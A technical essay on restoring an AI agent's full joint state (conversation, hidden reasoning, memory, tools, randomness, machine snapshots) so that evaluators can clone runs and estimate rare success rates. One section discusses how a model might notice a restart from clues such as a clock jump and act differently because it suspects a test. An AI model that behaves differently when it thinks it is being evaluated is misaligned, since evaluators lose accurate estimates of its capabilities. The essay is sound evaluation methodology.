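Since the 1950s, queueing theorists have added missing information to a state to make it Markov. For example, suppose customers arrive at random at a counter with one clerk and take varying times to serve. The number of people waiting is not generally a Markov state, because the next departure also depends on how long the clerk has been serving the current customer. Adding that time to the state makes it Markov. David Cox called such additions supplementary variables.

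López's counter of consecutive steps above the delay threshold is a variable of this kind. With the counter, failure can be identified from a single state, one where the counter is at 100 (five seconds of simulated time), instead of from a stretch of history. The counter can also measure progress toward failure, and López places one of the levels at 50.

López's counter is easy to restore because it is a number inside the simulator. With an agent, an evaluator may know a variable's value but be unable to restore it. For example, the evaluator may be able to count the submissions in the transcript, but this does not change the count on the grading server. In other cases the evaluator could set the variable but does not know its value. Copying the joint state avoids both problems for anything stored in the environment, even variables the evaluator never thought of. Supplementary variables are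 therefore most useful for the parts of the state the evaluator cannot copy.

### Hard cases

If the evaluator runs the grading server, the submission count is part of the environment, and a saved copy of the server includes it. If somebody else runs the server, a new account for each clone would allow all five submissions, and each clone would succeed with probability 0.096, about twice the correct average. However, if the record shows that the parent had one submission left, the harness can enforce that limit by letting one submission through and answering any others with the server's usual refusal. The server's physical state is still wrong, but the clone has the right chance of success as long as the server stores nothing else that affects it.

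**A clock** belongs in the state if anything in the task depends on the time. Time can affect a run in at least two ways. The first is through the time remaining before a deadline. López's simulations end after 60 seconds, so each saved state includes the time at which it was saved. A clone of an agent's run is more likely to succeed than its parent was if it receives a full new time allowance, and less likely if its time in storage counts against it. The second is through the date and time on the machine. The evaluator can set a restored machine's clock back to the moment of saving, but an outside service uses its own clock and may reject a login that expired while the run was in storage.

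Timers that the agent cannot see are harder to handle. Jiang gives the example of a system that waits a random interval between events. The hidden state is the time left until the next event. If this time is set to zero whenever the system is restored, the next event happens immediately. After a single restart, the later intervals are correct, but restarting at every step produces an event at every step. The splitting method restarts runs once per level, so a wrongly restored timer can affect the estimate each time.

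Suppose the agent started a background download ten minutes before reaching the level. A copy of the disk contains part of the file but not the running process that was fetching the rest. The clone's context still shows the download as under way, so the clone may wait for a file that will never be complete. Restarting the download is better, but it leaves the clone ten minutes behind its parent.

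If a download had been running for ten minutes when the run was cloned, the evaluator may be able to restart it and let it run for ten minutes before the clone continues, instead of copying its progress. The amount downloaded will differ from the parent's, but it will come from the right distribution if network conditions are similar and the agent never checked the progress. If the agent did check and saw that 62% had arrived after six minutes, the new download must also be at 62% after six minutes.

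SPROUT forbids background programs, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on the disk. A clone can therefore be faithful without a copy of the machine's memory, but the estimate applies only to an agent under this restriction. If the real agent can run background programs and succeeds more often because of it, the estimate will be lower than its true success rate.

Suppose the agent runs a program that generates a random password, registers it with a database, and keeps the connection open. The password is held only in the program's memory and never appears in the transcript or on disk. If the evaluator restores only the conversation and the files, the clone's transcript will show an open connection, but the clone will have no connection and no way to open one. If success requires the database, every clone will fail and the estimate will be zero, no matter how often the original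 runs would have succeeded.

A clone with a different password has the same chance of success as its parent, provided the database has the new password too. An evaluator who draws a new password must therefore use it in both the program and the database. If only the program gets the new password, each may look realistic on its own, but they will not match.

A mistake like this may also take a long time to show. Jiang proves that restored states can produce the right distribution for the next observation but the wrong one for later observations. A clone without its database connection might edit files and run tests for twenty turns, with the same outputs as a faithful clone, before it first queries the database.

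## The agent's side: conversation, memory, model settings and randomness

The context is usually the easier half of the joint state to save, because a language model keeps nothing between requests. The harness sends the full context again each time, as Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code. If an evaluator saves exactly what the harness would have sent next and sends it to the same model with the same settings, the reply comes from the same distribution as the original run's next reply.

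But the harness doesn't always have the full text of what the model reads. Providers encrypt some of it, keep some on their own servers, and shorten the text before it reaches the model. The table lists what determines the next action and how an evaluator using a provider's API (the interface through which programs send requests to the model) can restore it in 2026.

| What affects the next action | How to restore it | Main difficulty |
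|---|---|---|
| Visible messages and tool results | Send them again, or continue from the provider's copy | The provider may hide some of them from the model |
| Hidden reasoning | Return the encrypted items unchanged | The provider may discard them |
| Summaries of older messages | Return the summary that the run received | A new summary may keep different details |
| Memory files | Copy them with the disk, or from their own store | Clones may share one store |
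| Subagents | Save each one's conversation | Some may still be working |
| Tool definitions | Send the same list | The list may have changed during the run |
| Token and time budgets | Set the harness's counters to their saved values | A new session may start them from zero |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | Send the same values | The values may have changed during the run |
| Model version | Request the same dated version | The provider eventually withdraws it |

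### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act and can draw on it in later turns. In the grading-server example, an agent might work out in its reasoning why the server rejected a fragment, but write only "trying another format" in its visible message. A clone without that reasoning might need another submission to rediscover the cause.

Evaluators generally cannot read this reasoning, but they can save it. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the API returns the reasoning as encrypted items, which the harness passes back with the next request. Anthropic explains that the readable "thinking" in Claude's replies is a summary by a different model. Pasting that summary into a new conversation therefore doesn't restore the reasoning. Evaluators have to save each response in full, including the unreadable parts, and send it back unaltered and in order.

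Providers restrict what users can do with these items. OpenAI does so partly to prevent distillation, which means training another model on the reasoning. From GPT-6.2 onwards, its API drops a reasoning item if the user edits or inserts anything before it. The API also drops the item if the conversation moves to another organisation, another model family or a less capable model, or if the request carries a different end-user identifier. An evaluator who gives each clone its own identifier to keep the logs apart would therefore lose the reasoning from every clone.

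Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar check for recent Claude models. A block of reasoning is valid only after the exact instructions, tool definitions and messages that originally preceded it. If any of these differ, the API either returns an error or drops the reasoning and continues, depending on a setting. Reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 and several other models also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. In any other account, the API drops it without an error. An evaluator who spreads a thousand clones over several unlinked accounts to get around rate limits could lose the reasoning in most of them. According to Anthropic's support pages, whether the check applies depends on the model and on whether the account was created before 31 August 2026, so the same evaluation code can behave differently for two users.

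Both providers list the dropped items in the response's input_transformations field. The evaluator should check this field on the first request of every clone, because the clone will continue even if items are missing.

Restarting a clone with a user message such as "please continue" can also lose reasoning. OpenAI, like Bolin, uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, and models older than GPT-5.6 use only the reasoning from the current turn. The extra message starts a new turn, so these models no longer receive any reasoning from before the restart. The clone should receive only what the original run was about to receive, normally the results of its last tool calls.

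The saved conversation should also include any message labels. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends marking each of the model's messages as either commentary or a final answer. Without these labels, the model may treat an interim update as a final answer and stop early. Clones that stop early would make the estimate too low.

The evaluator can also leave the conversation on the provider's server. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes two ways to do this:

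- **Continuing from a response.** Each response has an identifier, and a new request can name any stored response as its starting point. A hundred clones can all continue from the same response, each on its own branch. OpenAI keeps these responses for 30 days by default, so a long evaluation could outlast its saved points.
- **Using a conversation object.** This is a single record that grows as the conversation goes on, and the 30-day limit does not apply. If a hundred clones continue the same conversation object, they will add to one another's history.

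### Compressed and edited contexts

A long run eventually fills the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. OpenAI returns the summary as an encrypted item that also carries some of the earlier reasoning. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes the same kind of encrypted item and tells users to pass it back unmodified. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says Claude writes its summary on Anthropic's server, and Anthropic's *Compaction* says the API then drops every message before the summary.

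If the run compacted its context into a summary before it reached the level, the clone must get that same summary, because summaries are random outputs of the model and a new one may keep different details. For example, if the run's summary left out the format the grading server expects, a clone that starts from the full transcript, or from a new summary that includes the format, has an advantage that its parent lacked. A new summary is a fair substitute only if the agent had not yet acted on the old one. If compaction happens after the level, each clone should produce its own summary.

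The full transcript can also contain more than the model receives. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that clear old tool results and reasoning on the server, just before the prompt reaches Claude. The evaluator has to save these rules along with the messages, because a clone that runs without the rules can receive tool results that were already cleared from its parent's prompt.

Anthropic's compaction can build a summary in the background while the agent keeps working. An evaluator who saves the run during this time gets the transcript but not the half-written summary. The simplest solution is to turn this feature off for all runs. The evaluator could also branch on the first turn after the summary arrives, as long as they count runs that end before then the same way as in any other delayed branching.

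Compacting a run before storing it changes the context at a point where the original run would have left it intact. It can also remove tools. OpenAI's automatic compaction preserves tools that a developer added partway through a conversation, but when the user triggers compaction explicitly, those tools are lost and the harness must supply them again.

A harness may edit a run's context because the run has been waiting. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour. InfoQ (2026) reports that a bug then cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the API was unaffected, so an evaluator with a different harness would not have had the problem. Even the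 intended behavior would have been a fault for splitting, because saved runs often wait hours for the rest of their stage to finish. Many clones would have started without reasoning that the uninterrupted runs still had.

### Memory files and subagents

Some agents write notes to themselves in memory files. If these files are on the agent's machine, a copy of the disk includes them. Other agents keep their notes in a separate database or with the provider, and the evaluator must copy those notes too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Besides notes, this information includes lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, login credentials, conditions that trigger an action, and records shared with other agents. Most of the research concerns how to accumulate and retrieve such information, and the survey calls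 rollback the rarest capability.

Each clone needs its own copy of the memory as it was at the branch point. If clones share one memory, and one discovers the server's format and writes it down, the next ninety-nine can read the note before they begin. They will then succeed more often than their parent would have, and the estimate will be too high.

When the harness reads a memory file also matters. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* notes that edits to this file do not apply mid-session. If the agent adds the server's format to the file before reaching the level, the original run continues with the old version in its context, but a clone started as a new session would probably read the new version. A faithful clone therefore needs the old text in its context and the new text on its disk.

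An agent may also hand part of its task to a subagent, which is a separate conversation with a model that ends with a report to the main agent. Once the report arrives, it is part of the main agent's context, and the evaluator can discard the subagent's conversation unless the main agent could ask it further questions. A subagent that is still working has its own context and may be about to change a file on the shared machine, so the evaluator has to save every active conversation and the machine together, while no tool call is running. If the harness cannot do this, the evaluator can make the main agent wait for its subagents in every run, including the original ones, but the estimate then applies to an agent that always waits.

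### Tools and remaining budgets

Tool definitions specify which tools the model can call and how. The harness sends them with its requests, so they are easy to restore if the evaluator records any changes made during the run. Restoring the definitions may not restore access to the tools. After OpenAI's compaction, for instance, the harness has to provide the current address and credentials again for some remote tools, even though the summary preserves their labels.

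The harness usually enforces turn or token limits with a counter, which a copy of the conversation does not include. Suppose a run is limited to 100 turns, reaches the level on turn 80, and then has a 1% chance of succeeding on each remaining turn. With 20 turns left, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 0.18. A clone whose counter restarts at zero has 100 turns left and succeeds with probability 0.63, so the estimate is about three and a half times too high.

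A token budget can affect the agent before it is used up. Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can warn the model to save important content to memory before compaction. If a clone's token count is wrong, the warning comes too early or too late.

The length limit on a single reply is also easy to overlook. OpenAI's output limit includes hidden reasoning, so a model that reaches it may stop before writing anything visible. Clones with a lower limit than the original runs will lose some of the turns with the longest reasoning, which may include the turns that matter most for a hard task.

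### Cached activations and rounding

As a model processes text, it calculates numbers called activations for each token. The server stores some of them in a key-value cache to reuse when processing later tokens. The evaluator cannot download this cache but doesn't need to, because a server can recalculate the activations from the text. In principle, the model's weights and the tokens fully determine them.

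In practice, the new activations may differ slightly because computers round. With ordinary floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition affects the last digits of the sums.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes most of the variation in responses to identical requests to batching. A server processes requests from many users together. The number of requests in the batch affects how the chip divides up each sum, and therefore how it rounds. The same batch would give the same results every time, but the batch depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control.

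A restart changes the grouping in another way. The original run calculated the activations for its own messages one token at a time. If the clone's server no longer has the cache, it processes the whole text in larger pieces. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example where software handles tokens in blocks of 32. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, software that treats the two groups separately uses three blocks for the first and two for the second. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fit into four blocks, so the software adds the numbers in a different order.

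The cache therefore holds a little extra state, the rounding errors of earlier turns. But uninterrupted runs can also lose their caches, for example when a command takes so long that the server discards them. There is also no obvious reason for rounding to favor success over failure.

The effect of rounding depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 1, the model chooses tokens with the probabilities it calculates, while at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token. Suppose two tokens are almost tied, and rounding moves the difference between their scores from +0.001 to −0.001. The first token's probability then falls from 0.50025 to 0.49975 at temperature 1, but from 1 to 0 at temperature 0.

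To see how often such ties occur, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

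Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the routines that do the sums with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS has built the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

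These methods require control of the server, so an evaluator can use them with open-weight models but cannot apply them to a commercial API. Splitting doesn't need them, because clones only have to follow the right distribution, not reproduce particular outputs. Deterministic serving is more useful for finding faults. If two supposedly identical contexts produce different text at temperature zero on such a server, rounding cannot be the reason.

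### Which randomness belongs to the state

Anything random that the run draws afresh on each turn belongs to the transition from one state to the next, and the clone should draw it again. Anything random that persists from turn to turn belongs to the state, and the clone should inherit it. (The random number generators on the agent's machine are part of the environment.)

The random choice of each token is normally a fresh draw. The batch size is only approximately one, because a server's load can stay high for hours. Anthropic notes that a router can switch models during a conversation, and so can a fallback after the first model refuses a request. Refusals are likely in tests of dangerous tasks. A clone should go through the router as usual if the router chooses a model independently for each request, but if it chooses once for the whole run, that choice is part of the state to save.

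To see what happens if clones draw a persistent choice again, suppose a router assigns half of all runs to version A and half to version B. With A, 1% of runs reach the level, and 2% of those succeed. With B, 3% reach it, and 10% of those succeed. The true success rate is

½ × (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.10) = 0.0016.

Three-quarters of the runs that reach the level use B, so their average value is 0.08. If the router assigns each clone to a version at random, only half of them use B, and the average falls to 0.06. The estimate is then 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012, which is a quarter too low. Redrawing any random outcome that persists through a run and helps it both before and after the level causes the same underestimate. Runs that reach the level are more likely to have had the helpful outcome, and some of their clones lose it when it is drawn again. An underestimate is the more dangerous error for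 an evaluator who needs an upper bound.

A seed is a number that determines a sequence of random choices. If the evaluator can set a seed and it stays fixed throughout a run, it is part of the state. But if clones inherit both the seed and the position in its sequence, they will all make the same choices, apart from any differences due to rounding. If the server instead restarts the sequence for each request, the first random number of every turn is the same, so the luck that got a run to the level continues. Giving the clone a new seed would then remove that luck, as the router did. The evaluator can avoid both problems by using a new, independent seed for every request, in the original runs as well as the clones.

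### Temperature and reasoning effort

Clones at temperature zero may be near-copies, because they differ only through rounding and any randomness in the environment. Many of the answers in the Feynman experiment were identical from beginning to end. A thousand clones of an agent at temperature zero may therefore produce far fewer than a thousand distinct outcomes. With fixed levels, this adds noise to the estimate but no bias. On a deterministic server with a fully predictable environment, the evaluator would learn nothing from cloning a run more than once.

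If the temperature is raised from its normal value once runs reach the level, so that the clones try a wider range of approaches, the result estimates the success rate of an agent whose temperature rises at that point. This is probably not the agent that anyone will use. If clones succeed with probability 0.01 at the normal temperature and 0.03 at the higher one, the estimate is three times too high. The estimate can also be too low, because a higher temperature can cause more mistakes in a task with many steps.

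In principle, the evaluator could correct for the raised temperature by weighting each clone by the probability of its text at the normal temperature, divided by the probability at the raised one. If the normal temperature is zero, the weight becomes zero as soon as a clone picks any token other than the most probable one. At other normal temperatures, the weights soon vary too much to be usable. If each token typically shifts the natural logarithm of the weight up or down by 0.1, independently of the others, 10,000 tokens typically shift it by 10, which changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000. It is better to use the higher temperature from the start of every run and report the result as the success rate at that temperature.

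Many evaluators cannot set the temperature. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, indicates that some of the company's reasoning models accept a temperature when reasoning effort is "none", but that GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it replies, and raising it after a run reaches a level changes the quantity being estimated, just as raising the temperature does.

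An evaluator can also change the effort by accident when restoring a run. OpenAI lets a harness change the effort partway through a conversation by adding an update item, but the API's responses continue to report the original setting. If a conversation began at "low" and an update later raised the effort to "high", an evaluator who copies the reported value and leaves out the update will restart the clone at "low".

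### Model versions

A clone must run on the same model as its parent. Providers often offer a model under both a general name, which may later refer to a newer version, and a dated name. OpenAI's API, for instance, offers both "gpt-5.1" and "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13". The dated name is safer for an evaluation that takes several weeks.

Dated versions are eventually retired too. OpenAI has announced that both of these names will stop working on 1 April 2027, after which nobody will be able to continue a saved GPT-5.1 run faithfully through this API. Another model could read the visible conversation but would choose its actions differently, and a model from another family would not receive the hidden reasoning.

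The evaluator should also keep the harness version fixed. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 to three changes in its own products, and found the API unaffected. If an evaluator using Claude Code had saved runs before one of these changes and cloned them afterwards, they would have been testing a different agent from the level onwards, even though the model's name stayed the same.

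### Whether a model can notice a restart

A model cannot detect a restart if its context is restored perfectly, because its next output depends on the text it receives, and that text is the same as the original run would have sent. It can detect the restart only if something differs, such as an added message, missing reasoning, a jump in the machine's clock or a program that has stopped. The evaluator can therefore prevent detection by avoiding these differences, without knowing how the model would react to a restart it detected.

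Some systems that restart agents add such a difference deliberately. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent's machine to an earlier state so that the agent can undo mistakes and try alternatives. After a restore, the system adds a description of the current state and the outcomes of earlier attempts from that point to the agent's context. This makes sense when the agent's conversation continues past the restore, because the conversation still describes changes that the restore has undone. In a Mario game, an agent that could retry from saved points in this way scored 15 times as much as one that could not.

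Splitting restores the context to the same moment as the machine, so the clone needs no such explanation. Telling it how other clones failed would give it information the original run never had and would probably make the estimate too high.

In SPROUT, the model reads feedback on its failed attempts, chooses where to restart, and uses that feedback to write the first turn of each new attempt. Liu and colleagues report that this raised the share of tasks GPT 5.6 Luna solved on one coding benchmark from 42.5% to 85.8%. Part of the gain comes from having up to seven extra attempts at each failed task, but the result also beat four independent attempts. This guidance is useful for solving tasks and for training, but an evaluator who borrows such software for splitting should switch it off and keep only the part that restores the joint state.

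An accidental clue could bias the estimate in either direction. A model that sees the clock jump by two days might conclude that it is being tested and become more cautious, which would make the estimate too low. Or it might recheck its earlier work and find an error that the original run would have missed, which would make the estimate too high. The evaluator can look for such clues by comparing the clone's first request with the one the original run sent at the same point, since the model could notice any difference between them.

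## The environment's side: files, running programs, snapshots and replay

The evaluator can rebuild a clone's environment from a snapshot or by replay. A snapshot is a saved copy of part of the environment from which new copies can start. Replay begins with a clean environment and repeats the run's recorded actions. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also considers undoing actions one at a time, but rejects this for general use because many actions, such as deleting a file, are irreversible.

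### What each kind of snapshot captures

Xu and colleagues argue that a snapshot must include at least the machine's files and its memory. The memory holds the running programs and any data they have not yet written to disk. Most of the usual tools save only part of this state.

| Method | Project files | Other files on the machine | Running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git copy | Most | No | No |
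| Container image | Yes | Yes | No |
| CRIU | No | No | Yes |
| Full virtual-machine snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Git is a program that records versions of the files in a folder, and several coding agents use it to let users undo changes. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, Cline and Hermes. Cline records the whole project folder after each edit or command. Hermes records it before an edit but skips any file larger than 10 MB. If an agent trying to guess a password had built a 40 MB list of candidates, a clone restored by Hermes might start without the list, although its context would describe how the agent made it. Neither Cline nor Hermes saves packages installed outside the project folder. Claude Code's snapshots cover only individual files and miss changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package, according to *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang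 and Zheng, 2026).

The state of the unsaved parts depends on where the evaluator restores the saved ones. On a fresh machine, the unsaved parts return to their original state, so the clone loses some of its parent's progress and the estimate can be too low. On the machine where the parent kept working, they stay in their latest state, so the clone may find a tool that its parent installed only after reaching the level, and the estimate can be too high.

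Wang and Zheng's system, BranchFS, gives each branch of a run a separate view of the project folder. It creates a branch in less than 350 microseconds and copies a file only when the branch first changes it. It does not copy memory, but Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux operation, branch(), that could handle both files and memory.

When BranchFS is used for splitting, clones should never commit their changes to the shared folder, because a commit invalidates all of the branch's siblings. BranchFS works this way because it is meant for agents that try several solutions and keep one. Suppose that in the grading-server example each successful clone commits its work, and the evaluator counts the invalidated clones as failures. Each saved run can then produce at most one success from its 100 clones, where the expected numbers are 2 and 7.76, so the estimate comes out about five times too low.

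A container is an isolated part of a machine with its own files and programs. Docker, the best-known container software, can save a container's files as an image, including any packages the agent installed. The image leaves out the memory, so every program that was running has to start again. It also leaves out folders the container shares with the host machine.

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) saves the memory of running programs, which Docker's images leave out, to disk and later restarts the programs from that point. It doesn't copy the files those programs use. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CRIU took 0.76 seconds to save and restore a program with 1 GB of memory, and Docker took 5.1 seconds for a container with 1 GB of changed files. The researchers also built a small tool that combines CRIU with a layered filesystem to save both memory and files. It took 1.1 seconds on the memory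 test and 2.5 seconds on the file test.

A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, and a full snapshot of one includes its memory, disk and operating system. The cloud service E2B, for example, pauses the machine briefly, copies its files and memory, and can start any number of new machines from that copy. But some tools save the memory and the disk separately. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) had to add a disk snapshot to the memory snapshot of Firecracker, a widely used program for running small virtual machines. If the harness runs on a different computer, the evaluator must also save the conversation, because a snapshot of the agent's machine won't contain it.

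Full snapshots are slow. Dong and colleagues report that pausing in E2B takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory, and Xu and colleagues needed almost six minutes to save and restore a virtual machine on Amazon's cloud. This matters less for splitting than for methods that save and restore on every turn, because splitting needs only one save per level if the harness can detect at the end of a turn that the run has just reached a level. In the grading-server example, the evaluator saves ten machines and starts 1,000 clones. At 1.3 seconds each, the restores take 22 minutes of machine time in total, which is little if each clone then works for an hour. Speed becomes important when the evaluator saves every turn to look for the crossing in the logs later.

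### Why all the parts must come from the same moment

The saved files and memory must come from the same moment. Suppose a program is downloading a file in the background, and the evaluator copies the disk when 62% of the file has arrived and the memory when 70% has. In the clone, the program continues from 70%, because its memory records that everything before that point is already on disk. The finished file is therefore missing the part between 62% and 70%. The program reports no error, and the clone may fail only when the agent tries to use the file many turns later.

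Even a disk snapshot alone can have this problem, because operating systems keep recently written data in memory for a while before putting it on the disk. If an evaluator copies the disk of a running machine without first forcing these writes, the copy may lack the last files the agent saved, even though the agent's context shows the commands that saved them.

Wu and colleagues give a precise condition for a consistent snapshot, adapted from 1980s work on distributed computer systems. They treat the conversation, the files, each running tool and each subagent as separate parts that change at their own pace. A snapshot is causally consistent if, whenever one saved part reflects an event, the other saved parts reflect every event in them that led to it. For example, a snapshot is inconsistent if a download program's saved state records that 70% of a file has been written but the saved disk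 contains only 62%.

The condition also applies to environments with several machines. Suppose the evaluator runs the grading server on a second virtual machine and saves the two machines half a minute apart without pausing the run. In between, the agent submits a fragment for the fourth time. If the server was saved first, the clone's context shows four submissions but the server has counted only three. The clone then has two submissions left instead of one, which raises its chance of success from 0.02 to 0.0396. If the server was saved second and the agent used its last submission in between, the clone has none left and cannot succeed.

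Even a consistent snapshot can omit a message in transit. If both snapshots are taken after the agent sends a submission but before the server receives it, neither machine's copy contains the submission, and the clone will wait for a reply that never comes. The evaluator can avoid all these faults by pausing every machine at the end of a turn, when no request is in transit, before copying any of them.

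Dong and colleagues make a similar argument about tree search, in which an agent repeatedly returns to earlier states to try alternatives. If only the files are restored, the agent remembers edits that no longer exist, and if only its memory is restored, it continues with files from another branch. They conclude that either mismatch breaks the search. This is plausible, but their experiments measure time and storage and don't test how much partial rollback changes the search's results.

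### Two ways to save on every turn

DeltaBox, a system by Dong and colleagues, saves an agent's files and memory together in about 14 milliseconds and restores them in about 5. Consecutive states of a run are nearly the same, so DeltaBox is fast because it copies only the differences.

DeltaBox stores the files in a stack of layers, of which only the top one is writable. To save the files, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To restore them, it returns to the list of layers from the saved point and adds an empty layer on top. Restoring takes the same time however far back the saved point is.

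DeltaBox saves the agent's memory with fork, the standard Linux operation for duplicating a running program. When the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's reply, DeltaBox forks the agent's program and freezes the duplicate. To restore that state, it forks the frozen duplicate, and the new program continues from the instruction after the save. The programs share their memory until one of them changes it, so almost nothing needs copying at first. In Dong and colleagues' main design, the harness runs inside this program, so the conversation returns to the same moment as the files. DeltaBox also saves the memory with CRIU in the background, in case it later has to discard the frozen duplicate to free space. If the agent has other programs running, DeltaBox uses CRIU alone, because fork would not duplicate them.

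On tasks from the Django software project, Dong and colleagues measured these average times:

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 15 ms | 5 ms |
| CRIU with a copy of the files | 390 ms | 512 ms |
| Firecracker, saving changed memory only | 479 ms | 1,334 ms |
| Firecracker, saving all memory | 9,463 ms | 251 ms |

In a search with 100 steps, saving and restoring took 3–6% of the total time with DeltaBox and 47–77% with two systems based on virtual machines.

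This speed comes with weaker isolation, because DeltaBox runs all the branches of a task inside one virtual machine. The branches share its operating system and every file outside the project folder, none of which DeltaBox saves. If one clone writes a useful script to a shared folder, the others can find it there, although their parent never had it. Running each clone in its own virtual machine would prevent this.

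DeltaBox also has an option to skip the snapshot after commands that only read, such as displaying a file, and rerun them when it restores the state. An evaluator should leave this off. If the agent displayed a log that another program was still writing, rerunning the command could put different text into the clone's context.

SPROUT, the training system by Liu and colleagues, gives each run its own virtual machine and saves the machine's disk but not its memory. After every turn, it records which disk blocks have changed and stores this record with the matching context. To create a clone, it starts a new virtual machine from the saved disk. The snapshot covers the whole disk, including packages outside the project folder, and each clone writes its changes to a separate layer.

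Saving the disk is enough because SPROUT bans background programs and saves only between turns. If a run passes a level on the second of four tool calls in a turn, the clone must therefore start after the fourth.

The ban covers only programs that the agent starts. If the task includes a database server that starts when the machine boots, that server restarts in every clone and loses whatever it held only in memory, such as open sessions. Some Linux systems also keep their temporary folders in memory, and a restart empties them. An evaluator should check for both before relying on disk snapshots.

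An evaluator who wants to test the agent without this ban can wait until a run reaches the level, branch at the first turn after that which ends with no background program running, and count runs that end before such a turn the same way as in any other delayed branching. This will not work if the agent starts a server and leaves it on for the rest of the run, so the evaluator then needs a full snapshot.

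### How often current tools restore a mismatched state

Wu and colleagues tested how well five agent frameworks restore a run. In their model, a snapshot saves only some parts of the run. Restoring it returns those parts to their saved states, but the other parts are in whatever state they happen to be in, and the outside world is in its current state. This combination may never have occurred in any real run.

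They used 347 tasks from two collections, most of them command-line work, and ran each task in all five frameworks, for 1,735 executions in total. In each execution they picked one saved point at random, restored it with the framework's own tool, and compared the result with the original run. They counted a difference only if it involved something that could change the outcome of the task. The table shows how many of each framework's 347 executions had at least one problem of each kind.

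| Framework | What it saves | Missing internal state | Inconsistent parts | Outside world had changed | Rerun took a different path | Outside effect forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation and progress | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | Conversation and progress | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | Project files | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | Project files and task history | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
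| E2B | Whole machine | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All | | 1,166 | 489 | 198 | 1,174 | 40 |

Internal state was missing in 67.2% of all executions and the saved parts were inconsistent in 28.2%, but neither problem occurred with E2B's full-machine snapshots. Hermes and Cline had inconsistent parts in about 70% of their executions. Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately. Hermes restores the chosen file version but rewinds the conversation by only one turn, however old that version is. LangGraph and CrewAI had no inconsistencies, but they save no project files that could conflict with the conversation. CrewAI's zero for changes in the outside world is not very reassuring either, because its snapshots came from the start of the task, before there was any progress to clone.

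Wu and colleagues counted how often a relevant mismatch occurred, so these figures don't measure changes in the success rate. They checked the counts by hand and found that 98.7% of the problems their software reported were real. A missing file may make success impossible, or the agent may notice and recreate it in one turn. A file left over from later in the run may even help. To learn how far a mismatch shifts an estimate, an evaluator would have to compare the success rates of restored and uninterrupted runs.

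The fourth column counts reruns that took a different path. These don't indicate a fault for splitting, because Wu and colleagues let the model choose its actions again after the restore, and an evaluator wants clones to make different choices. Because the model chose again, the 67.7% of executions in that column doesn't measure how often replaying the recorded actions would give the same outputs.

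### What a full snapshot still disturbs

Even if a snapshot contains every file and program, the clone can still behave differently from its parent, because the programs rely on some things outside the machine. Common causes are clocks, network connections and random numbers.

When a restored machine starts, its clock may continue from the moment of saving or jump to the present. A jump can end a command that had a time limit, trigger a scheduled job, or make a login on the same machine expire. None of this happens inside the environment if the clocks on all the evaluator's machines continue from the saved moment. The agent's conversation can also depend on the time. Wu and colleagues searched their saved states for expressions whose meaning depends on the circumstances and found 1,357. The most common was "now", which occurred 222 times. If an agent has noted that a password is valid for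 ten minutes from now, the note stays correct in the clone only if the clock hasn't jumped.

A network connection survives a snapshot only if the snapshot includes both ends, as it does when both programs run on the same virtual machine. If the other end is on a remote computer, Xu and colleagues note, that computer keeps its own record of the connection, including the login and the sequence numbers of the data exchanged, and the restored machine no longer matches it. With splitting, 100 clones also cannot all continue one connection, so most will get an error that their parent would not have seen. Dong and colleagues avoid this for the connection to the language model by giving it to a separate program that DeltaBox never copies, but connections opened by the agent's own tools need other solutions. If the evaluator also runs the remote computer, each clone can have its own copy of both ends.

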